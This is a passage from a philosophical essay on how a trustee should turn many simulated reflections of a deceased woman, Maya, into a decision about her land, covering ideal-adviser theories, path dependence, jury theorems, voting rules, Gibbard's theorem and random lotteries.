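Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't show that such an adviser is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. The review also suggests a more modest adviser, who knows everything the person is capable of knowing. This adviser is easier to believe in but gives the one-answer view less support, because what a person can appreciate may depend on the life they have already led. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, thinks the objection succeeds against Railton's view as usually stated.

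Kawall defends ideal observers against a related worry, that humans could never know how such a being would react. Kawall replies that we can predict how a bat will behave without being able to echolocate, and that predictions about an ideal observer also only need to be reliable. If so, the trustee may not have to simulate the adviser in full, but there must still be a definite reaction for it to predict.

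The LessWrong post suggests instead that an AI could simulate many versions of the person, extrapolated from different times of life and along different paths, and have some of them vote and trade with one another as a parliament. No version would then have to live every life. crazy88 and the co-author add that a theory of what it is for something to be good for a person has to give a clear answer in every case, whereas the AI only has to find out with reasonable accuracy what is good for the person.

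The parliament avoids the trouble with memory, but it starts from disagreement among the versions, and its result may depend on the voting rules and on who gets a seat. To count it as a way of finding the single answer, one would have to show that any reasonable parliament reaches the same result.

### The same facts in a different order

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose work Gloor quotes at length, worries that there may be too many ideal selves. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, since no human brain could hold full information. The present Carlsmith could become such a being in many ways. Every version might learn the same facts, read the same novels and have the same experiences, but end up with very different values because these came in a different order. Ordinary lives often seem to go this way. A person falls in love, moves to another state, takes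 up the partner's favorite philosopher, makes new friends, and ends up caring about different things.

This is the possibility that Railton set aside with his "if." A small model shows how it could happen to someone who never contradicts herself. Gloor mentions a model in which a person's attachment to their principles strengthens whenever they reach a stable view. As a simple version, suppose Maya's leaning toward wild land starts at 0. A walk in the woods adds 3 and her neighbor's letter about rents subtracts 2, but anything that goes against her current leaning has only half its usual effect. If she walks first, she goes up to 3 and then down to 2, and keeps the land wild. If she reads the letter first, she goes down to −2 and then up to −0.5, and builds homes. Now let her go over everything again in the same order:

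| Times through | Walk first | Letter first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | −1.5 |

More reflection makes both Mayas surer of themselves and moves them further apart.

A defender of the one-answer view could reply that the runs disagree because of the rule that halves unwelcome considerations, which looks like bias. Without that rule, Maya ends the first pass at 1 in either order and keeps the land wild. If path dependence always came from faults like this, the trustee could remove them and the runs would agree.

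Carlsmith replies that it is hard to say what counts as a fault here. We can recognize a bias in arithmetic because it produces wrong sums. But on the theories he discusses, the result of ideal reflection determines what is valuable for a person, so there is no separate answer to check it against. He imagines a robot with "maximize paperclips!" written in a slot inside it. One could make the robot much smarter and count any change to the slot as an error. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions for reflection to sort out. The Maya who comes home from her walk as a protector of wild places may regard her new resistance to the letter as part of her character.

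Railton can resist some of this, since he bases the standard on facts about the person and not on the adviser's reactions. That works well for Lonnie, who is dehydrated whatever anyone thinks. It is less clear that there is a similar fact about which of two characters Maya should grow into. The facts about her include her ability to acquire new tastes, and she may be equally able to acquire those of either character.

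Carlsmith doubts that letting Maya decide for herself which ways of reflecting count would settle much. People may be as torn about how to reflect as they are about everything else, and the procedure a person picks might depend on the weather or on what they had for breakfast. Asking what procedure she would pick after ideal reflection is circular, because one would first have to know which reflection is ideal. Her approval of a procedure afterward isn't enough either, because someone who has been skilfully brainwashed will often approve of that too. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's account has trouble meeting all its goals at once for things that are good in themselves.

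Shemmer gives an example in which nobody has made an error. A fully informed self has a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require, and then wants the actual person to convert too. Another self with the same information might never have converted. Shemmer thinks this indeterminacy would be a serious problem for Railton, because on Railton's view the procedure is our only way to say what is good for someone.

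Shemmer therefore considers limiting the adviser to advice that someone could in principle justify to the actual person, or at least to someone that person had reason to trust. A warning that the glass of gin is really petrol passes this test because the person already wants to live. If an adviser tastes vanilla ice cream, comes to prefer it and recommends it, the recommendation fails unless it serves something the person already wants or should want. The rule excludes many unforced changes in preference, but Shemmer points out that it also excludes much that we ordinarily think is good for people. A trustee that applied it to Maya could correct her mistakes about where the stream floods, but might then have no advice on whether she should prefer woods or homes.

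Improving a procedure until its results agree is also risky. In the small model, the trustee could make every run end with wild land by always starting with the walk, or with homes by always starting with the letter. A simulator that reuses the same random draws would give 100 identical runs whether or not Maya herself would waver. So an improvement needs a justification besides the agreement it produces. Correcting a false belief about flooding, for example, would be worth doing even if it made the runs disagree more.

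Runs could also agree and still be wrong. Carlsmith wonders whether every version of a person might come to accept some wrong idea on the way to full information, whatever they did to avoid it. Gloor imagines a candy so delicious that many people would give up all their other values for more of it. They might feel that they had discovered a moral truth, and if every run included the candy, the runs could agree completely.

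### What the possible selves have in common

Carlsmith does not conclude that reflection is useless, and he offers those who think it has one answer a fairly good reply. Perhaps the order of learning matters less as reflection goes on, and a wide range of sensible procedures end up in much the same place. Nobody has shown that they don't. Even without full convergence, his possible selves would probably agree on a lot. Few of them would spend their lives eating as many bricks as possible or filling the universe with helium. If almost none of them want something, wanting it is very likely a mistake for him, even if they disagree about everything else.

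Ideal observer theories can make the same concession. Ben-Moshe quotes Thomas Carson's suggestion that if all ideal observers agree about only some moral issues, the theory supports a position between objectivism and relativism. Only the issues on which they agree would have a common answer.

Partial agreement is most useful where it goes against what the person now believes. Suppose Maya's will tells the trustee to fence off the stream, and all 100 simulated Mayas drop the idea after learning that a fence would kill the trout. The trustee has a good reason not to build the fence, even though the runs still disagree about the land. Yudkowsky makes this point with the example of Fred and the diamond, and it doesn't require Fred to have a single extrapolated preference about everything.

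However, the common ground does little to help choose among A, B and C, because for every pair of these plans, some of Maya's runs prefer one and some prefer the other. It does rule out a toxic waste dump, but Maya would already reject that without the simulations.

### Evidence on whether reflection narrows the spread

On the one-answer view, Maya's runs disagree because they are unfinished, so longer and better reflection should bring the chance that two runs disagree down from 63.5% toward zero. This prediction is hard to test on people because nobody can return a living person to the same starting point and have them reflect again. The available experiments measure related things.

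*Fallible but improvable* (2026) examines what people do when they reconsider their own moral judgments. In its main experiment, 1,313 participants judged five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The two cases in each pair were morally equivalent, so a consistent person would give both the same rating. In the first round, people rated the two cases differently 62% of the time. They then answered again in one of three ways. Some saw the cases separately, some saw both cases of a pair on one screen, and some also saw their earlier answers and had to assess whether these were consistent.

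| Second round | Inconsistent pairs that became more consistent | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved | Average drop in a person's inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases shown separately | 56% | 38% | 23% |
| Cases shown together | 68% | 52% | 38% |
| Together, with the consistency question | 66% | 51% | 48% |

The inconsistency score adds up the gaps between ratings over all five pairs. Seeing the cases together reduced inconsistency significantly more than seeing them separately. The extra benefit of the consistency question could be due to chance. People who openly recognized their inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some left it alone, and others reduced theirs without recognizing it.

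Some of the improvement in the first two columns would happen without reflection. If answers are partly random, pairs that had a gap in the first round will tend to have a smaller one in the second. But this can't easily explain the drop in the overall score, which includes the pairs that started out consistent. Even in the group that saw the cases separately, the average score fell from 5.11 to 3.68 out of a possible 25. So people seem to make their moral judgments more consistent when they get the chance, even in a short online experiment.

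That is good evidence that reflection makes one person's judgments more consistent with each other, but the one-answer view requires separate reflections to agree. Reflection can make each run consistent while making the runs disagree. Suppose two runs of the same person both start by rating one case 2 and its twin 5. One run resolves the conflict by rating both cases 2, and the other by rating both 5. Each run is now perfectly consistent, but the runs gave identical answers before reflecting and now differ by 3 on both cases. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, since each participant reconsidered only once.

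A run settling down is also no sign of convergence. Gloor notes that a person whose reflection has an endpoint has to become less open-minded as they approach it, because they must eventually commit to something. Each of Maya's runs will therefore look settled by the end of the year, whatever conclusion it reaches.

Experiments on order effects come closer to comparing runs, although they compare groups of people. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and others the same moral scenarios in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward. This roughly fits the small model of Maya. An accident of order influences a judgment, and the person may then adopt a principle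 that fits it.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), added a forced delay during which participants were encouraged to think of other versions of the case and other ways to describe it. The delay did not reduce the effects of order and wording, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues were no less susceptible. This counts against the idea that knowing the arguments well makes their order irrelevant. It doesn't refute the hope of eventual convergence, because a short pause allows far less reflection than a year of thought, let alone fifty.

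Computer simulations can restart the same reflection any number of times. Andreas Freivogel's *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023) uses a formal model of reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. Simulated thinkers who started with different views did not always end with the same ones, but the process increased agreement. Results like this depend on how the model weighs judgments against principles, and the simulated thinkers are far simpler than people. Still, partial convergence fits the evidence better than complete agreement or endless drift, and both Gloor and Carlsmith take the possibility seriously.

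The trustee could test the prediction on Maya more directly by extending the simulated year to ten and seeing whether the split changes. It could also borrow from Gloor's description of an ideal place to think, where people can experiment on copies of themselves to learn what they would have valued if they had read the same authors in a different order. Each simulated Maya would read how the other 99 decided and why, and then think again. A Maya who learned that she favors homes only because she read the letter before taking the walk might discount her verdict, or might decide that she is glad it happened that way. The trustee would have to make sure that she wasn't just joining the majority, for example by telling half of the Mayas that most runs chose A and the other half that most chose B, and seeing whether their verdicts depend on the reported majority or on the reasons.

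## Acting on the most frequent verdict

If Maya's runs still disagree after all this, the trustee could count their verdicts and act on the most common one. This mode rule keeps the land wild, since A has 45 of the 100 runs. The rule uses only the first choice from each run, so the trustee doesn't have to assume that a 7 in one run is as strong as a 7 in another. It also involves no randomness once the runs are finished, so anyone who checks the count will reach the same decision.

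Those advantages are practical, and they don't show that the most common verdict is what Maya wanted. The usual argument that it is what she wanted assumes that reflection has one answer and that each run is an unreliable reading of it.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote is correct when individual voters are often wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his assumptions in modern form. Voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, p is more than 1/2, and one voter's mistakes are independent of another's. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 100%.

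Say the trustee has only two plans to choose from, and each run finds the one Maya really wants 60% of the time. A majority of three runs is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

So the most frequent verdict among three runs is right about 65% of the time. This rises to 75% with 11 runs and 98% with 101, according to *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001).

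We can also use a finished count to calculate how likely the winner is to be right. Suppose both plans were equally likely to be right beforehand, and runs are right 60% of the time whichever plan is correct. Each run for a plan then multiplies that plan's odds of being right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. When Maya's runs choose between A and B alone, B wins by 55 to 45, and this lead of ten gives B odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If each run is right only 55% of the time, the odds are about 7 to 1. If runs are right exactly half the time, the count is no evidence for either plan, and if they are right less often than that, the majority is probably wrong.

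Maya's trustee has three plans, and no verdict has a majority. List and Goodin prove a version of the theorem for this situation. Each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, and the probability can be well under 1/2. If voters choose the correct option 40% of the time and two wrong ones 35% and 25% of the time, the correct option's chance of winning outright grows like this:

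| Number of voters | Chance that the correct option wins |
|---|---|
| 11 | 41% |
| 101 | 69% |
| 301 | 83% |
| 1,001 | 97% |

This would support A, provided that the plan Maya really wants is also the one she is most likely to choose in a run. The theorem assumes this and so can't be used to show it. Perhaps the simulator is bad at writing a moving case for a compromise, so that even if Maya really wants C, she would usually choose A or B. More runs would then make the trustee more confident in the wrong plan.

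There also has to be a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the voters deliberate, which is a problem if the verdicts come from path dependence. In the small model of the walk and the letter, the most frequent verdict depends on how often the simulator is set to put the walk first. Wild land wins if the setting is 60% of runs, and homes win if it is 40%.

List and Goodin point out that majority rule can also be defended as fair to voters, whether or not there is a correct answer. That defense seems less relevant here, because voters have their own lives and have to live with the result, while the 100 runs are all attempts to learn about one person.

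### How many runs are enough

Even if the most frequent verdict is the right one to follow, 100 runs might not identify it. Suppose the simulator would produce A 45% of the time and B 35% of the time if it ran forever. In 100 runs, A's lead over B averages 10 but varies by luck, with a standard deviation of:

√(100 × (0.45 + 0.35 − 0.10²)) = 8.9

B therefore finishes ahead of A about 13% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. Two trustees who each did 100 runs would disagree about whether A or B was ahead roughly 23% of the time. With 1,000 runs, A's average lead is 100 and the standard deviation is 28, so B finishes ahead about once in 5,000 attempts.

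Close contests need many more runs. To reduce the chance of naming the wrong leader to 1%, the trustee needs about 430 runs if the true shares are 45% and 35%, but about 43,000 if they are 40% and 39%. In the second case, a slight change to the simulator could also reverse the true order, and all of Maya's land would then go to a different use.

### Mistakes that every run shares

Extra runs only remove sampling error. Condorcet's theorem also requires voters' mistakes to be independent, an assumption that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated." Even jurors who never talk to one another will tend to make the same mistake if they all hear the same convincing liar. Maya's runs could share mistakes in the same way, because they all use the same letters, record of her choices and simulator.

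Suppose records like Maya's give a fair picture of the person in 80% of cases and a misleading one in the other 20%.

| Record | Share of cases | Chance that one run is right | Chance that a majority of 101 runs is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 80% | 70% | nearly 100% |
| Misleading | 20% | 20% | nearly 0% |
| All cases | 100% | 60% | 80% |

Each run is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority verdict of 101 runs is now right 80% of the time instead of 98%, and a million runs would do no better. In general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the majority of a very large group is right when the facts its members share favor the right answer, wrong when they favor the wrong one, and right half the time when they favor neither.

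Once the letters and the simulator are fixed, the runs are independent, because each makes fresh random draws. But p is then the chance that this simulator reaches the right verdict from these letters, and it need not be more than 1/2. With enough runs, the trustee will know very precisely what its simulator tends to conclude from Maya's letters, which may not be what Maya would conclude.

The simulations of real people by Park and colleagues suggest a serious problem with acting on the most frequent verdict. The simulated answers hardly varied between runs, yet about 27% of them didn't match the real person's. Taking the majority of 100 runs would leave nearly all of these mismatches in place.

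Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that large groups, though still fallible, can be more accurate than small ones. Their theorem requires helpful conditions to be at least as common as equally unhelpful ones. For example, voters must be 60% reliable at least as often as they are 40% reliable. Otherwise, counting more runs can make the majority verdict less accurate. Suppose each run is right 90% of the time when the record is fair, which it is in 55% of cases, and 40% of the time when the record is misleading. A single run is then right 67.5% of the time, but the majority of a very large number of runs is right only about 55% of the time, because it is almost always wrong when the record is misleading.

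The trustee could make the mistakes less uniform by using several simulators, or by giving each run only some of the letters, though a run that sees fewer letters will probably be less accurate. It would be better to find out more about Maya. Another hundred runs would only produce more interpretations of the same letters, whereas a long talk with her sister might turn up something that none of them mention.

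### A plan that most runs rank last

A ranks first in 45 runs but last in the other 55, so it loses to both B and C head-to-head. It wins the count only because those 55 runs are split between B and C.

The full rankings are also hard to explain as noisy readings of a single preference. If each run started from one true ranking and made occasional mistakes about pairs of plans, small departures from that ranking would be more common than large ones. If the true ranking were the most common one, A, C, B, with 45 runs, then its reverse, B, C, A, should be the rarest, but 35 runs have it. No run has A, B, C or C, A, B, which each differ from A, C, B by a single swap. The runs seem instead to fall into separate groups, which could result from path dependence or from different guesses about Maya.

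The result also depends on how finely someone divides up the plans. Suppose the options again include A*, the version of the wild-land plan with the footpath on the other bank of the stream. The simulated Mayas who favor wild land don't care where the footpath goes, so their 45 votes split into about 23 for A and 22 for A*. B now wins with 35, and the trustee builds homes, even though no simulated Maya has changed her mind about anything that matters to her. With three versions of the wild-land plan and two of the housing plan, the wild-land versions might get 15 votes each and the housing versions 18 and 17, so C would win with 20. Copies also caused trouble for Luce's rule, as with the red and blue buses, but by gaining too many votes rather than by splitting them and losing.

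If the runs write their own plans instead of choosing from a list, perhaps no two will end with exactly the same verdict. The trustee then can't use the mode rule until it decides which verdicts count as the same.

### Pairwise majorities and groups of similar plans

One repair is to choose the plan that beats every other plan in a head-to-head majority vote. For Maya this is C, which beats A by 55 to 45 and B by 65 to 35. Adding A* doesn't change this, because C also beats A* by 55 to 45 and the votes between the other plans stay the same.

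List and Goodin compared how often several voting rules select the correct option. With 51 voters who each have a 40% chance of ranking the correct option first and a 30% chance of ranking each of two wrong options first, the correct option wins 67% of the time if voters name only their first choices, 74% under pairwise majority, and 76% under the Borda count, which gives points for every place in a ranking. List and Goodin conclude that with a reasonable number of voters, the choice of rule makes little difference to accuracy.

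That conclusion doesn't apply to Maya. List and Goodin filled in the lower places of each voter's ranking by keeping the relative probabilities of the remaining options unchanged, which amounts to applying Luce's rule repeatedly. Under that assumption, the most popular first choice also tends to win the head-to-head votes. Maya's runs don't follow Luce's rule, and A loses both of its head-to-head votes.

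Condorcet thought the option most likely to be correct was the pairwise winner if voters were very reliable about each pair, and the Borda winner if they were barely better than chance. H. Peyton Young later restated this in modern terms, though *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* describes his analysis of the likeliest winner as apparently flawed. The trustee doesn't have to settle this, because C is both the pairwise winner and the Borda winner. In the Borda count, with two points for first place and one for second, C gets 120 points and the other plans get 90 each.

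Pairwise majority needs a full ranking from every run, which the trustee already has. It doesn't remove the luck of the draw, since with true shares of 55% and 45%, 100 runs would favor A over C about 16% of the time. A more basic difficulty is that there may be no winner. Imagine that the runs had come out like this:

| Number of runs | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 34 | A, B, C |
| 33 | B, C, A |
| 33 | C, A, B |

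A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 67 to 33, and C beats A by 66 to 34. Every simulated Maya has a consistent ranking, but the majorities form a cycle. A trustee that always followed the majority could pay a surveyor to replace A with C, pay again to replace C with B, and pay a third time to get back to A. List and Goodin show that under their assumptions such cycles become very rare as the number of voters grows. A cycle that persisted through thousands of runs would be a reason to doubt that the runs were noisy readings of one preference.

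Another repair is to group similar plans before counting. If A and A* count as one plan, wild land has 45 runs again and wins. It's easy to agree about a footpath, but C is partly a wild-land plan and partly a housing plan, and the trustee could group it in several ways. Say it first chooses the group with more votes and then takes a majority vote within that group:

| Grouping | First vote | Second vote | Result |
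|---|---|---|---|
| Each plan separate | A 45, B 35, C 20 | | A |
| Plans that keep some woods (A, C) or none (B) | 65 to 35 | C beats A, 55 to 45 | C |
| Plans with one use (A, B) or two (C) | 80 to 20 | B beats A, 55 to 45 | B |

Any plan can win, depending on which similarity the trustee thinks is important. If the trustee is cautious and groups two plans only when every run is indifferent between them, a single simulated Maya who slightly prefers the east bank would be enough to separate A from A* and give the land to B.

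### My Favourite Theory and the size of the stakes

Philosophers have argued about similar rules for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Under My Favourite Theory, a person follows the theory they find most probable. Under My Favourite Option, they choose the act that is most likely to be right, adding up the probabilities of all the theories that recommend it. The mode rule is closer to My Favourite Option because it counts all the runs that reach the same verdict, whatever their reasons.

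The difference would matter if 25 of Maya's 45 wild-land runs were about wildlife and 20 were about peace and quiet. The most common evaluation would then be the one behind the 35 runs that favoured homes, so a version of My Favourite Theory would pick B, while the mode rule would still pick A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, My Favourite Theory depends on how one divides up the theories, and My Favourite Option depends on how one divides up the options, which is the problem A* caused.

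Both rules also ignore how much is at stake. Suppose 51 runs end in a slight preference for one plan, and the other 49 end in the verdict that it betrays everything Maya cared about. The mode rule and pairwise majority both go with the 51. MacAskill and Ord argue in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* against both of the rules from moral philosophy, and think the stakes should count as well as the probabilities.

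An example from the philosopher Frank Jackson makes the point without any moral theories. A doctor can give a patient with a minor skin complaint a drug that will very probably help but won't completely cure it. There are two other drugs, one that would cure the complaint completely and one that would kill the patient, and the doctor can't tell which is which. The doctor should obviously prescribe the first drug, even though it has no chance of being the best one and each of the others has a 50% chance.

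The mode rule can never choose a plan like the safe drug, because no run would rank it first. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, ran into this problem when they trained simple AI agents to act on several moral theories at once. In one of their methods, each theory had a limited number of votes to use across a series of decisions. A theory with only a slight preference could put all its votes behind its favorite, which could leave the agent unable to choose a good compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman attribute this to tactical voting, but the mode rule has the same fault even without it.

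A defender of the mode rule can reply that any appeal to higher stakes assumes we can compare strength of preference across runs, and the rule was attractive because it made no such assumption. Johan Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory for a similar reason, but in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) he rejects it with an argument that needs no comparisons between theories.

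The argument also applies to the trustee. Suppose it thinks Maya is equally likely to have cared most about wildlife or about housing, and it is about to read letters that will make one of these 55% likely. It will then choose between a bold plan, worth 5 by the likelier value and 1 by the other, and a cautious plan, worth 4 by either. If the trustee always acts on the likelier value, it will choose the bold plan whatever the letters say.

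Now suppose that Maya in fact cared most about wildlife. There is a 55% chance that the letters will point to wildlife, so by that standard the bold plan is worth on average:

0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 1 = 3.2

The cautious plan is worth 4. The figures are the same if she cared most about housing. So the trustee can work out, before opening the box, that always following the likelier value will do worse on average, whichever value she had. It never has to weigh a unit of wildlife against a unit of housing to do this. The available plans oddly depend on what the letters say, but Gustafsson gives a longer example without that feature.

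If 55 of 100 runs went along with the letters, a trustee using the mode rule would choose the bold plan every time. Pairwise majority and the Borda count would select the same plan, since all three rules agree when there are only two plans. Gustafsson argues that any rule that avoids comparing strength across theories will either fail in this way or let options that are no longer available affect the choice.

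## Sampling one deliberation at random

Under the sampling rule, the trustee acts on one run drawn at random. This rule also avoids comparing strength of preference across runs, but it doesn't always follow the most common verdict.

If Maya had lived to take her year of reflection, she would have taken it once and acted on her conclusion. If the simulator is accurate, drawing one run at random gives each outcome for the land the same probability it would have had then. The mode rule changes those probabilities by turning a 45% chance of wild land into a certainty.

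Sampling also avoids some of the mode rule's practical problems. Adding the second wild-land plan, A*, splits the votes for wild land, but the chance of choosing wild land stays at 45%. Brandt (2017) calls this kind of stability cloning-consistency in *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of rules that mix voting with chance. Sampling is also less sensitive to small errors in the simulator. In a close contest, a slight error can reverse the mode rule's decision, but under sampling it changes each plan's chance by about one percentage point.

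The mode rule ignores the 35 runs that favor homes, while sampling gives them weight in proportion to their number. Brandt presents this as protection against the tyranny of the majority, but also shows that it satisfies fewer voters on average. If two of three voters prefer one option and the third prefers another, majority rule satisfies two-thirds of them. Drawing a voter at random gives each of the two a 2/3 chance of getting their way and the third a 1/3 chance, so the expected share of satisfied voters falls to 5/9.

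### Gibbard's theorem

When the voters are people, this rule is called random dictatorship. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved the best-known result about it in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), where he asked which voting systems never reward a voter for lying.

The mode rule sometimes rewards lying. Suppose the simulated Mayas know that the trustee will count their verdicts. The 20 who want C rank A last, and they can see that A is about to win with 45 votes. If they all vote for B, B wins with 55. Under the sampling rule, a Maya's vote only matters if the trustee draws it, and she then gets whatever she put first, so she can't gain by naming anything except her real favorite.

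Gibbard studied systems that take a ranking from each voter and assign each option a probability. He called a system strategy-proof if no voter can ever raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever utilities lie behind their true one. He proved that every strategy-proof system is a lottery, with odds fixed in advance, over two kinds of simpler system: those in which a single voter's ballot decides everything, and those in which only two particular options can ever win. For example, drawing two options from a hat and holding a majority vote between them is a lottery over systems of the second kind.

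A corollary, which Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, adds the conditions that there are at least three options and that an option has no chance of winning if every voter prefers the same alternative to it. The only strategy-proof systems left are those that pick a voter, with odds fixed in advance, and adopt that voter's first choice. If every voter must also have the same chance of being picked, the result is random dictatorship.

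The theorem assumes that voters rank the options without ties. *Rolling the Dice* describes the usual way to handle ties, in which voters take turns in random order and each keeps only their favorites among the remaining options. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties is both strategy-proof and efficient, where efficiency applies to lotteries as well as single options.

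Gibbard called such lotteries "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide, and took the theorem to show how much one has to give up to prevent lying. Brandt is more positive about them, because giving every voter the same chance is at least fair.

The trustee may not need to prevent lying, because it can read each run's evaluation directly and a simulated Maya doesn't have to know that there are others. Ecoffet and Lehman make a similar point about AI agents that act on several moral theories, since a program can compute what a theory prefers but has to ask people what they prefer. If the method doesn't have to be strategy-proof, the theorem gives the trustee no reason to sample. The theorem would matter more if the trustee let the simulated Mayas read one another's verdicts before thinking again, because a Maya who knows the count could vote tactically.

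### Whether possible selves can have a claim to a chance

People often draw lots because it seems fair. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe two patients who need the same kidney equally badly, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Giving the kidney to the first patient outright and tossing a coin for it both end with one patient getting it, and the two possible outcomes are equally good. Many theories of rational choice therefore rank the two policies equally. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better, because it gives the second patient a "fair shake" too.

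The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness explains why. According to Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly*, a claim in this theory is a reason to give someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person, and fairness requires treating equal claims equally. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only perfectly fair course is to give it to neither, which would be a terrible waste. A lottery is second best, since it at least gives both patients the same chance. If claims differ in strength, Broome proposes a weighted lottery. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016) describes this as a lottery in which each person's chance matches the relative strength of their claim.

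This theory's reason for holding a lottery does not apply to Maya, although a lottery weighted 45, 35 and 20 resembles the kind it prescribes. The patient who loses the coin toss goes home without a kidney, but if the trustee draws a run that favors homes, there is no other Maya who has to do without her woods. There was only one Maya, and the 100 runs are attempts to work out what she would have wanted.

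Broome opposes simply weighing claims against one another because that would ignore the separateness of people. *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, 2012) contrasts this separateness with the unity of an individual. Someone who accepts a painful operation now for better health later doesn't owe her present self a coin toss. Maya's possible selves seem even less entitled to one, since at most one of them would ever have existed.

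Sufficiently detailed simulations might be people in their own right, and might then have claims about how the trustee treats them, such as whether it can switch them off. It's harder to see why they would have a claim to the land, which Maya left to be used as she would have wanted. If they did, the trustee could create as many new claimants as it liked by running the simulator again.

Or Maya herself may think a cause she served for forty years deserves a chance. That would be her preference, so it should appear in the scores. Bradley and Stefánsson report that Broome replied to Diamond in a similar way, arguing that if the fairness of a procedure matters, it belongs in the description of the outcome. The trustee could ask each run to score "homes, chosen by lot" separately from "homes." Some people may want to randomize, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' model allows, and if Maya's runs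 gave the lottery higher scores, the trustee would have a good reason to hold one.

Other considerations can outweigh even real claims to fairness. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five anyway. So even if Maya's possible selves did have claims, the trustee would still have to ask how much it would lose by drawing lots.

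### Why a draw can't beat the best plan

Suppose first that one verdict is what Maya really wanted, and that the shares of the runs are the odds on each. A trustee that picks A is right 45% of the time. A trustee that samples is right only when the verdict it draws happens to be the true one:

0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.365

Sampling reproduces Maya's pattern of verdicts exactly, but it is right less often than always choosing her most common verdict. Similarly, suppose someone wants a banana on 30% of days, and no one can predict which days. An assistant that never buys one is right 70% of the time. An assistant that buys one on a random 30% of days matches the person's pattern but is right only 58% of the time, because it mostly buys bananas on the wrong days.

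Now suppose there is no single true verdict and the best plan is the one with the highest average score. The sampling rule can then expect each plan's average, weighted by its chance of being drawn:

0.45 × 4.5 + 0.35 × 4.5 + 0.20 × 7.15 = 5.03

This is better than the 4.5 that the mode rule gets by choosing A, but only because the draw sometimes selects C, and choosing C outright gets 7.15.

The same reasoning works for any standard that gives each plan a value and judges a lottery by its expected value. The value of the draw is then a weighted average of the plans' values, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. The draw equals the best plan only when every plan it might select is tied for first. Icard (2021), in *Why Be Random?*, notes that standard decision theory allows randomizing essentially only to break ties. Icard also quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who found it difficult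 to accept that serious people would base important decisions on a coin flip.

A common explanation for seemingly random behavior is that the decision-maker has limited computing power. If the trustee had only enough computing power for one run, acting on that run would be sensible and would amount to the sampling rule. But limited computing power doesn't justify ignoring 99 runs when the trustee has already finished 100.

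A defender of sampling might say that the trustee doesn't know which plan is best, and that a random draw is at least safer than trusting the majority. A draw is sometimes safer. In the earlier example where Maya's record was misleading in 45% of cases, a single run was right more often than the majority of a very large number of runs.

But the trustee can do better still by looking at the count, if it knows how the splits arise. A fair record produces a split of about 90 to 10, and a misleading one produces a split of about 60 to 40 in which the minority is right. The trustee would then follow the majority when the split was lopsided and the minority when it was close, and would almost always be right. Without these figures, it couldn't tell that sampling was safer than counting.

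The defender could also refuse to average the scores, because a 7 in one run may not mean the same as a 7 in another. This doesn't save the sampling rule in Maya's case. Each run can judge the lottery by its own scores, with no comparison between runs:

| Runs | Score for C | Expected score of the draw |
|---|---|---|
| 45 that choose A | 6 | 5.7 |
| 35 that choose B | 7 | 4.9 |
| 20 that choose C | 10 | 3.75 |

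For example, the runs that choose A give the draw a score of 0.45 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.20 × 6, or 5.7. All 100 simulated Mayas would prefer C for certain to the draw, so a trustee that samples anyway overrules every one of them. This assumes only that her scores reflect how she would weigh one gamble against another.

Gibbard proved that this problem is general. If there are at least three options, and the system must be strategy-proof and never select a lottery when every voter would prefer another, then one fixed voter must decide every outcome. Any draw that gives more than one voter a chance of being chosen will therefore sometimes produce a lottery that all of them would exchange for a compromise.

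Ecoffet and Lehman give an example with two moral theories. One option scores 100 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 100, and a third scores 99 on both. Drawing a theory at random and choosing its highest-scoring option never selects the third. If each theory is equally likely to be drawn, the expected score on each is 50, compared with 99 for the third option.

Gustafsson's argument about the unread letters also counts against sampling. If 55 of 100 runs follow the letters, a trustee who samples has a 55% chance of choosing the bold plan. Whichever value Maya had, this gives an expected 3.56, which is better than the mode rule's 3.2 but worse than the 4 that the cautious plan guarantees.

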